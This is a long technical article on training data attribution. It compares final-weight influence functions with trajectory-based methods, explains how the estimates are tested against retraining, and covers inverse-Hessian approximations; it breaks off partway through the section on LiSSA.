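# Estimating Training-Sample Influence from Final Weights with Hessian Approximations, Compared with Trajectory-Based Methods

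## What training-sample influence is and how estimates of it are tested

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training data. The central question is how a given output would differ if the model had never seen a given example. Researchers use the answers to debug wrong predictions, select better training data, and study what large language models generalize from.

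Retraining without an example would measure its influence directly, but a training set may hold millions of examples, and each would need its own training run. Researchers therefore estimate influence, using two families of methods. Final-weight methods need only the finished model and its training data, and work from the curvature of the loss at the point where training stopped. Trajectory methods also use information recorded during training, such as checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Proponents of the two approaches disagree about whether the finished model holds enough information, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as the right answer.

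### The quantities involved

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. GPT-2 small, a language model that recurs in attribution experiments, has 124 million of them. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the network does on one example $z$, and training tries to lower the average over all $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

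The gradient is the vector of slopes, one per weight, that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases:

$$\nabla J = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_p}\right)$$

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient, over and over, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

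In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, and the weights start from random values. A number called the seed controls these random choices. Two runs on identical data with different seeds generally end at different weights, which causes many of the problems described below.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j}$$

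The Hessian describes how the loss curves around a point. A small move in a sharply curved direction raises the loss a lot, while even a large move in a flat direction barely changes it. Curvature matters to attribution because it determines how far the weights move before settling when an example is deleted. For GPT-2 small, the full Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries, which is too many to write out in practice.

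The test input of interest is the query, $z_q$. The measurement $f$ is the number computed on it, which may be its loss, or the margin by which the model prefers the correct class. The influence of a training example $z_m$ in a dataset $D$ is the change in that number when the example goes:

$$\text{influence}(z_m) = f\big(z_q, \theta(D \setminus z_m)\big) - f\big(z_q, \theta(D)\big)$$

$\theta(D)$ denotes the weights that training on $D$ produces. A positive score means that removing the example raises the measurement, so the example was helping if the measurement is the query's loss and hurting if it is the margin. The literature has no agreed sign convention. For instance, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so its positive scores are negative here.

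Frank Hampel developed influence functions in the 1970s within robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot greatly change. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the present methods to that work. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) credits the formula, which combines two gradients with the inverse of the Hessian, to a 1982 book on regression by R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg.

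### What the investigator has to work with

The methods an investigator can use depend on who trained the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three levels of access, all of which include the training data.

At the highest level of access, the investigator has the training algorithm and can retrain the model on any subset of the data to see what happens. Developers studying their own models have this access, at least in principle, and so do academics working on small benchmarks. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, 12,000 times on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 labelled training images.

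If checkpoints are available but training cannot be rerun, the investigator still has intermediate weights or gradients, along with details such as learning rates. This access, too, is mostly limited to the developer. The records need not be complete. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran their trajectory method on six checkpoints per training run in most of their experiments.

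At the last level of access, only the final model is available. People who download an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish their models, have this level of access, and so do developers who cannot afford another training run. Outsiders also need the training data, because without it they have no samples to attribute the model's behaviour to. Wei and colleagues point out that what is being studied changes with the level of access. Retraining reveals the behaviour of a training algorithm, checkpoints describe one particular run, and the final weights are the model that people will use.

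### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining applies the definition of influence literally by deleting one example, training again, and taking the difference between the results. Scoring every CIFAR-10 training image once this way takes 50,000 more training runs, but the amount of computation is arguably the smaller problem.

A neural network trained twice on the same dataset can end up with different weights, although the definition treats $\theta(D)$ as a single value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe training as sampling weights from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The difference between one run that includes the example and one run that leaves it out therefore reflects both the effect of the deletion and the randomness of the two runs.

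Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much randomness in training obscures the effect of deleting an image. They used datasets small enough to check every pair of training and test images: one had 150 training images of handwritten digits, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. For each deletion, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without, took the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the change in loss differed reliably from zero. Each test gave a p-value, the chance that noise alone would produce a change at least that large. If deletions had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging about 0.5. The averages were 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When the researchers fixed the starting weights and varied only the order of the batches, the averages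 dropped to 0.025 and 0.487, which makes the random starting point the larger source of noise. Some pairs showed a stable effect across seeds, but they were rare.

The natural remedy is to average over many seeds, which defines a sensible target, the expected effect of a deletion, but this takes a very large number of training runs. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimate that for the median query the variance between seeds is 3.43 times the variance between random half-size subsets of the data. Each of the 50,000 training pictures has an even chance of being in such a subset, so if their individual effects roughly add up, the variance between subsets is about 12,500 times the square of a typical single effect. The noise in one training run is then around 200 times the typical effect of one picture (the square root of 3.43 × 12,500), and averaging it away would take tens of thousands of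 runs per picture. Pictures with unusually large effects could be detected with far fewer runs, which fits the few stable pairs that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Bae and colleagues compared attribution methods on data removals of different sizes. When they removed a single example, agreement with retraining fell sharply for every method they tried. The methods use quite different approximations, so they are unlikely to have all failed for separate reasons, and noise in the retraining results is the more likely cause. Some researchers avoid this noise by continuing to train the finished model without the example instead of retraining from scratch, though this measures a different quantity.

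### The linear datamodeling score

The test that most recent work relies on removes a large part of the data at once. Park and colleagues introduced it as the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It takes $M$ random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_M$ of the training data, usually half the size of the original. On each subset someone retrains the model with several seeds and averages the measurement on the query; call the average $F(S_j)$. The attribution method, which has seen none of these retrained models, supplies a prediction by adding up its scores $\tau$ for the examples that the subset leaves out:

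$$g(S_j) = \sum_{z_i \notin S_j} \tau(z_i)$$

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, meaning the correlation between their rankings. With no ties, and with $d_j$ for the difference between a subset's two ranks,

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

The final figure is an average over many queries.

For a toy training set of four examples, A to D, a method might estimate influences of +0.30, +0.10, −0.05 and +0.02 on the query's loss. Four subsets of two examples each might give the following results.

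| Kept | Left out | Predicted change in loss | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | −0.03 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| A, C | B, D | +0.12 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| B, D | A, C | +0.25 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| C, D | A, B | +0.40 | 4 | 0.93 | 4 |

The method has swapped the middle two subsets. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the 24 ways to order four subsets, four score 0.8 or better, so a random ordering would do as well one time in six. Tests therefore need many subsets or many queries.

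The signs are easy to get wrong. Park and colleagues define the prediction as a sum over the examples *kept*, which suits scores that describe the effect of an example's presence. Applying their sum to the removal scores in the table exactly reverses the predicted order and gives −0.8.

The usual protocol uses 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set. Bae and colleagues used 5 seeds per subset for text models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for small regression networks, with up to 2,000 queries. Extra queries take little compute because each retrained model can be run on all of them, and the same collection of models can be used to test any number of attribution methods. Even so, CIFAR-10 alone required 2,000 training runs. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did 1,000 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 for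 a single experiment. Some work uses fewer subsets. The benchmark in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, has 50, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reduces the number from 100 to 64 for diffusion models, a type of image generator.

### Reading a score

A score of 1 means that the method put every subset in the right order, and a score of 0 means that its ordering was no better than chance. Vary and colleagues found that predictions and retrained outputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution fairly closely. Under that assumption, a score of 0.5 means that, given two random subsets, the method correctly picks the one with the higher output about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Good methods score in this range. Wang and colleagues report around 0.5 in many settings for a carefully computed final-weight estimate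 from one model, and often 0.6 after averaging the estimates from several models.

Part of the gap between such figures and 1 belongs to the test. Seed noise that survives the averaging in $F(S_j)$ pulls the measured correlation towards zero, and Vary and colleagues give the size of the pull. In terms of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, with $R$ seeds per subset and a ratio λ of seed variance to subset variance,

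$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

On CIFAR-10, where λ is 3.43, a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with five seeds and about 0.48 with one. The same paper estimates λ at 0.19 for QNLI, a sentence-pair task, and at 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so the maximum score with five seeds is above 0.95 for both. A score of 0.5 is therefore closer to the maximum on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI, and scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable. Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are much safer, because the noise shrinks all their scores by the same factor. The noise can also be estimated from the spread between seeds and then subtracted. With that correction, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer training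 runs.

The LDS has two built-in limitations. It uses only ranks, so a method could overstate every influence tenfold without lowering its LDS. It also evaluates sums of individual scores, which can miss interactions between examples. For instance, removing either of two near-duplicates may have little effect, while removing both does real damage. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), one predictor, given whole subsets, ranked the retrained outcomes with a correlation of 0.738, but its LDS was 0.386. This second limitation matters less when comparing final-weight and trajectory methods, since both normally produce additive scores.

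Averaging over seeds also hides a training point's effect on the spread of predictions. In a one-dimensional regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A test based on averages would rate that point as unimportant.

Halving the dataset is a much larger change than deleting one example, so results from the first may not apply to the second. Bae and colleagues varied the fraction of data kept and found that the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring. In a more targeted test, they removed the training examples that a method rated most helpful to a correctly classified test image, retrained, and checked whether the model now misclassified the image. This tests the top of a method's list, the part that most users look at. However,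 it takes a lot of compute, because the removed examples differ between methods and each method therefore needs its own retraining, up to 1,800 runs per method in their set-up.

### Mislabelled examples as a test

Another test avoids retraining and so takes much less compute. The experimenter corrupts some of the training labels, trains one model, ranks the training examples by their attribution scores, and counts how many of the corrupted ones appear near the top. The experimenter knows in advance which labels are corrupted, and finding bad labels is also useful in itself.

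Finding mislabelled data is weak evidence that a score measures influence. A wrong label tends to leave an example with a high loss and a large gradient, so almost any score that grows with the gradient will flag it, whether or not the score can predict how removing the example would change the model's output on another input. Park and colleagues warn that results on such auxiliary tasks may depend too heavily on the details of the task to be compared across settings. TracIn, a trajectory method that multiplies gradients at several checkpoints and ignores the Hessian, has done well at finding mislabelled data, but Bae and colleagues consider its connection to retraining unclear. In their LDS comparisons on models trained close to convergence, it did worse than influence functions, the standard final-weight method.

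## The case for the final weights: the inverse-Hessian formula

Influence functions use a derivative to estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining. Deleting an example reduces its contribution to the training loss to zero. Influence functions calculate how the trained weights change when that contribution shrinks by a tiny amount, then extrapolate linearly to full deletion.

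### Deriving the formula

Take one training example $z_m$, multiply its loss by $1+\varepsilon$, and leave the others alone. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1 deletes the example. Write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the weights that minimize the adjusted objective:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ J(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} L(z_m, \theta) \right]$$

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) sets up the derivation this way. This setup requires a unique minimum, since otherwise $\theta(\varepsilon)$ could be any of several sets of weights. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) ensures this by assuming the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

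At the bottom of the bowl the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Here the derivation needs training to have finished. If the optimizer stopped early, the left side is not zero even at ε = 0.

Because the equation holds for every ε, the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is zero too. This step needs losses with second derivatives, and it gives

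$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla^2 L(z_m, \theta(\varepsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

At ε = 0 the bracket is just the Hessian $H$. Solving for the rate of change means inverting $H$, which is possible only if the loss curves in every direction. Along a perfectly flat direction the loss does not determine where the weights should settle. With an invertible Hessian,

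$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

Going from ε = 0 to ε = −1 along this slope gives the predicted effect of deletion on the weights:

$$\theta(D \setminus z_m) - \theta(D) \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

The linear approximation is reliable only if the change is small. One example out of 50,000 contributes 1/50,000 of the objective, so assuming a small change is often reasonable when deleting a single example.

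By the chain rule, the change in the measurement is the query gradient times the change in the weights:

$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(z_q, \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

This last step is also a linear approximation, because $f$ may curve over the distance the weights move. Koh and Liang's formula describes upweighting an example instead of removing it, so it has the opposite sign and no factor of $1/N$.

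### Three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single weight $w$ that minimizes the average of half the squared errors:

$$J(w) = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{(w-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(w-2)^2}{2} + \frac{(w-6)^2}{2}\right]$$

The loss is smallest at the mean, $w = 3$, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 changes $w$ by $(1/3)(-3) = -1$. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

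All the assumptions about the minimum hold here, and the error comes entirely from the size of the change. Reducing the contribution of the 6 by a tenth moves the minimum by −0.103, while the formula predicts −0.1. The gap widens for a full deletion because the formula still uses the curvature of all three examples. The two remaining examples have less total curvature, so $w$ shifts further than predicted.

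A Newton step corrects for this. Newton's method jumps straight to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the current point. Starting from the trained weights and using only the remaining data, the jump is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{Newton}} = \frac{1}{N} H_{\setminus m}^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta), \qquad H_{\setminus m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \neq m} \nabla^2 L(z_i, \theta)$$

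The remaining curvature is 2/3, so the Newton step is $-1$ divided by $2/3$, or −1.5, which is exact. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error of the Newton step involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss, so the error is zero when the loss is quadratic.

The drawback is cost, since every deletion needs a new inverse. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, propose a compromise. They compute the Newton step for each example on its own and add up the results when several examples go. In linear and logistic regression (the latter being a linear model that outputs a class probability), each of these steps is the ordinary influence multiplied by a single number:

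$$\text{rescaled influence} = \frac{\text{influence}}{1 - h_m}$$

The leverage $h_m$ is the fraction of the curvature in an example's own direction that comes from that example. Each of the three numbers contributes a third of the curvature, so $h_m = 1/3$ and the factor is $1/(1 - 1/3) = 1.5$.

| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled | Newton step | True change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
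| 2 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The last row shows where the compromise is inaccurate. Rescaling corrects for the curvature lost by removing each number alone, but removing both leaves only a third of the original curvature, so the rescaled sum is only half the true change.

In linear regression without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the leverages add up to the number of weights, so the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Rescaling therefore hardly matters when there are far more examples than weights, but it matters a great deal when the two numbers are close. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and sounds, and on word counts from emails. Three of the five datasets in their main comparison had roughly three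 to five times as many examples as features. The numbers were closer for the emails and for a set of 1,800 dog and fish pictures with 2,048 features. The researchers removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, choosing some sets at random and others for their similarity or predicted influence, and refitted the model each time. On all five datasets, rescaled influences closely matched the refitted results, while ordinary influences mostly underestimated them. The two estimates converged with strong regularization or many more examples than features.

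They also planted a mislabelled copy of a test image in the training data and predicted how removing it would change the model's output on the test image. Ordinary influence functions tended to understate the effect. The rescaled version still had visible errors on the sound dataset. All the tests used logistic regression, so they provide little direct evidence about deep networks, where computing a separate correction for each example is also harder.

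A later paper puts rates on the difference. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse logistic regression on random Gaussian features, with $N$ examples, $p$ weights and $k$ random deletions, where $k$ and $p$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the typical errors in the weights scale as

$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kp}{N^2}, \qquad \text{gap between Newton step and influence function: } \frac{k^{3/2}p^{1/2} + k^{1/2}p^{3/2}}{N^2}$$

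For a single deletion, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{p}$, or roughly ten for a model with a hundred weights. With $n$ training examples, both errors shrink as $1/n^2$ while the effect of the deletion shrinks as $1/n$, so the influence function is still accurate when there is plenty of data.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be a dot product of two gradients, which takes far less compute. The dot product measures whether the training example and the query pull the weights in the same direction, but it ignores how far the weights can move.

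Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss is steep in the first (curvature 100) and flat in the second (curvature 1). The query gradient is (1, 1), and a training example has the gradient (10, −1). Their dot product is 10 − 1 = 9, which makes the example look helpful to the query. The inverse Hessian divides the first term by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, giving 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the example is harmful. (Both figures omit the common factor of $1/N$.) The example's large gradient in the steep direction moves the first weight only a little, because the loss on the rest of the data rises quickly there. Its small gradient in the flat direction moves the second weight further, because that loss barely rises. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

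They found the same reversal in real data when they compared the full formula with a version without the inverse Hessian, using a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so two images never have a negative dot product, and the simpler version rated every training 7 as helpful for recognizing a test 7. According to the full formula, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

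### Why the final weights could be enough

The strongest argument for final-weight methods starts from the strictly convex case, where every optimizer that runs to convergence reaches the same weights, whatever the starting point or batch order. The same is true when the model is retrained after a sample is deleted. The sample's influence is the difference between these two sets of weights. Since the data alone determine both, influence does not vary with the random seed, and checkpoints would only record a path that does not affect it.

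This case is common in practice. Many people freeze a pretrained network and fit only a logistic regression on its outputs, and with a little regularization that regression has exactly one minimum. For full networks the guarantee is weaker. Rubinstein and Hopkins show in their accuracy paper that strong curvature is needed only near the Newton step. If the remaining data's loss is well curved and smooth there, the step lands close to a local minimum of that loss. So there is a nearby solution for the model without the example, and the final weights are enough to find it. The theorem does not imply that retraining from scratch would end at that solution instead of another one. The view that final-weight methods measure something other than retraining starts from this gap.

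The practical advantages don't depend on how that dispute comes out. An investigator needs no record of learning rates, batch order or optimizer. One expensive computation also serves every training example. The investigator first solves for a single vector that depends only on the query,

$$s = H^{-1} \nabla f(z_q, \theta)$$

and then takes its dot product with each training gradient:

$$\text{influence}(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, s^\top \nabla L(z_i, \theta)$$

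For a dataset of 50,000 images, this takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product and 50,000 gradients, compared with 50,000 training runs. Large networks need approximations to compute $s$ at all, but it is still computed once and reused with each image's gradient. Because the scores add up, sorting them also finds the set of a given size with the largest predicted effect.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

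Statisticians had used the formula for decades, mostly on small problems, such as one classic paper's 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning by computing $s$ without writing out the Hessian, and checked the predictions against actual deletions.

Their main test used a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the loss closely matched the actual changes. The derivation holds almost exactly in this setting, because the loss is convex, the optimization had finished and there were tens of thousands of examples. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the formula works in other settings.

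The second test deliberately broke the assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of the digits. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. They added damping of 0.01 to make the matrix invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The network was tiny even for 2017, and the "actual" changes came from deleting an image and training the existing model for another 30,000 steps, which avoids most of the seed noise. Both facts limit what the correlation shows, though people have often taken it as evidence that influence functions work on neural networks.

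They also suggested why unfinished training might do limited harm. If the gradient at the final weights is not quite zero, a Newton step includes an extra movement towards the minimum, but to a first approximation this movement is the same whichever example is deleted. It therefore shifts all the predictions for a query by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

The requirement for second derivatives mattered in practice. A support vector machine is a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. This loss has no useful curvature, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletions. When Koh and Liang used a slightly rounded version of the loss for the influence calculation only, the correlation with retraining results rose to 0.95.

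Influence scores can be used to find problems in training data. In one example, the researchers trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They first removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The problem was not apparent from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But when the researchers calculated each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children scored 30 to 40 times higher than any other patient. In a separate test on spam emails with 10% of the labels flipped, ranking emails by their influence on their own loss found the flipped labels faster than ranking them by training loss.

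### Removing groups

Many practical questions concern sets of examples, such as everything from one website or one annotator. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences. This cannot be right for very large groups. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influences of all the examples do too, and the formula predicts that deleting the entire dataset would change nothing. In the three-number example, the predicted changes from deleting 1, 2 and 6 are +0.67, +0.33 and −1, which sum to zero.

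Koh and colleagues tested how well the sum of individual influences predicts the effect of removing a whole group. They trained a logistic regression on each of five datasets and built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They made most of the groups coherent, for instance by clustering similar examples or collecting those with high influence on the same test point, because the approximation should be least accurate for such groups. The sums were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. For naturally occurring groups, they used a language task with almost 400,000 sentence pairs and removed each crowdworker's examples in turn. The predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's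 influence.

The underestimates have the same source as the missing half unit in the three-number example. For $k$ identical copies of one training point with leverage $h$ each, Koh and colleagues derive

$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{summed influence}}{1 - kh}$$

With a leverage of 0.01, the sum is wrong by 1% when one copy is deleted and by a factor of two when 50 are. Rescaled influence functions would not help much, because they apply the 1% correction to each copy separately and don't account for the overlap. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for them assumes that different examples affect mostly different directions.

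Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed artificial datasets on which the summed influence and the Newton estimate had opposite signs, so good rankings are not mathematically guaranteed. The *Rescaled Influence Functions* paper offers a likely explanation. If most examples have similar leverage, the sum is too small by a similar factor for every group, and the ranking stays the same. On one of its datasets, of cat and dog pictures, the groups differed enough that ordinary influence functions ranked them wrongly, while the rescaled version remained accurate.

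A different correction addresses the query's side of the formula. Suppose the query in the three-number example is the value 2, with loss $(w-2)^2/2$. At $w = 3$ the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. Deleting the 6 moves $w$ by a predicted −1, so the formula predicts that the loss falls by 1, to −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the curvature of the query loss. With δ for the predicted change in the weights when a group $S$ goes, and $H_f$ for the Hessian of the measurement,

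$$\text{influence}(S) \approx \nabla f^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_f\, \delta$$

In the example, the extra term is +0.5, so the predicted fall shrinks to 0.5, compared with a true fall of 0.375. For a group, the extra term is a sum of contributions from pairs of examples. A pair's contribution is positive when both examples affect the measurement in similar ways, so near-duplicates no longer count as independent evidence.

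Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, using groups of very similar examples. The plain sum ranked groups well on some handwritten-digit data, but its correlation was close to zero on the hardest combinations, so the high figures from 2019 do not carry over to neural networks in general. Adding the interaction term improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) had earlier proposed a different correction, which expands the response of the weights to second order. It improved correlations on linear models, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in their tests.

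They also used the scores to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, picking 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice, apparently because the top examples were too similar. Adding the interaction term raised the average to 66.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting examples by their similarity to the task worked better than selecting with the interaction term. Downstream accuracy is only indirect evidence about influence, but the below-random average is a practical reason to be wary of selecting data by individual scores alone.

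The sum of a group's influences can also be near zero when its members have strong effects, since half may raise the query's loss while the other half lower it. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) divide a group into clusters that affect the model in similar ways, then adjust the weight of each cluster's contribution using the curvature of the removed examples. Their estimates were more accurate than the plain sum, but they measured accuracy against the results of a modified objective that keeps the new model close to the original, and did not compare the estimates with retrained models.

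## How the inverse Hessian is approximated in large networks

The influence formula requires the vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$. Even a model with a million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it directly would take around $10^{18}$ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights.

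Inverting the Hessian would be a problem even with unlimited memory. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Inverting the matrix means dividing by every eigenvalue. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies of deep networks that found a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. Dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies the gradient's component in that direction, including any noise, by 10,000. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in that direction, so the point is a maximum along it rather than the minimum that the formula requires, and the predicted effect has the wrong sign. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) notes that negative eigenvalues occur in practice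 and are not necessarily small.

### Damping

Nearly every method adds a positive number λ, the damping, to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting. This raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors alone. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma_j$, the inverse now multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j + \lambda} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{\sigma_j}$$

With a damping of 0.1, the multipliers change as follows.

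| Eigenvalue | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.2 | −5 | −10 |

Damping hardly changes the multiplier in steep directions and limits it to 1/λ in flat ones. If λ is too small to push a negative eigenvalue above zero, damping moves it closer to zero and makes the multiplier larger in magnitude, as the last row shows. Most methods therefore first replace the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

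Very large damping makes all the multipliers nearly equal, and the influence formula then ranks examples by the plain dot product of gradients. λ therefore determines how much of the curvature the estimate uses, and the values used vary widely. Koh and Liang used 0.01 on their small convolutional network. Klochkov and Liu used 5 for language models whose largest eigenvalues run from the hundreds into the thousands. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) sets each layer's λ to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, so it also changes the quantity the formula estimates.

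Klochkov and Liu suggest that in a language model, the steep directions, which the damped inverse suppresses, might correspond to grammar and common words, which nearly every training text affects, and the flat ones to more specific content. They paired ten factual sentences with paraphrases and measured the similarity between all 20 using OPT 1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike when the inverse Hessian reweighted their gradients than when the gradients were compared alone, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. With only 20 sentences, this is suggestive at most, but it fits their comparison with search engines, which give less weight to words that appear in every document.

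### Solving for one vector at a time

Solving $(H + \lambda I)s = v$, where $v$ is the query gradient, gives $s$ without computing the whole inverse. Some solvers only need to multiply the matrix by vectors. The product $Hu$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction $u$. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, computes $Hu$ without forming $H$, in about the time it takes to compute one gradient.

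The method of conjugate gradients turns the equation into a minimization problem. The solution is the vector that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}s^\top (H + \lambda I)s - v^\top s$$

as long as all the damped eigenvalues are positive. The method minimizes along one line at a time and chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. Apart from rounding errors, it reaches the exact answer in at most as many steps as there are weights, and usually comes close much sooner. Koh and Liang used it for their most exact results. The drawback is that every step needs a Hessian-vector product over the full training set. Small random batches would be faster, but the choice of directions relies on the matrix staying the same from step to step, and Wang and colleagues note that conjugate gradients tends to struggle with the noise.

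### LiSSA and the Neumann series

LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, tolerates random batches. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it for training convex models, and Koh and Liang borrowed the part that estimates the inverse. It starts from the geometric series, which expresses division as repeated multiplication:

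$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \ldots \qquad \text{for } 0 < a < 2$$

The Neumann series is the same identity for matrices. For a symmetric matrix $A$ whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2,

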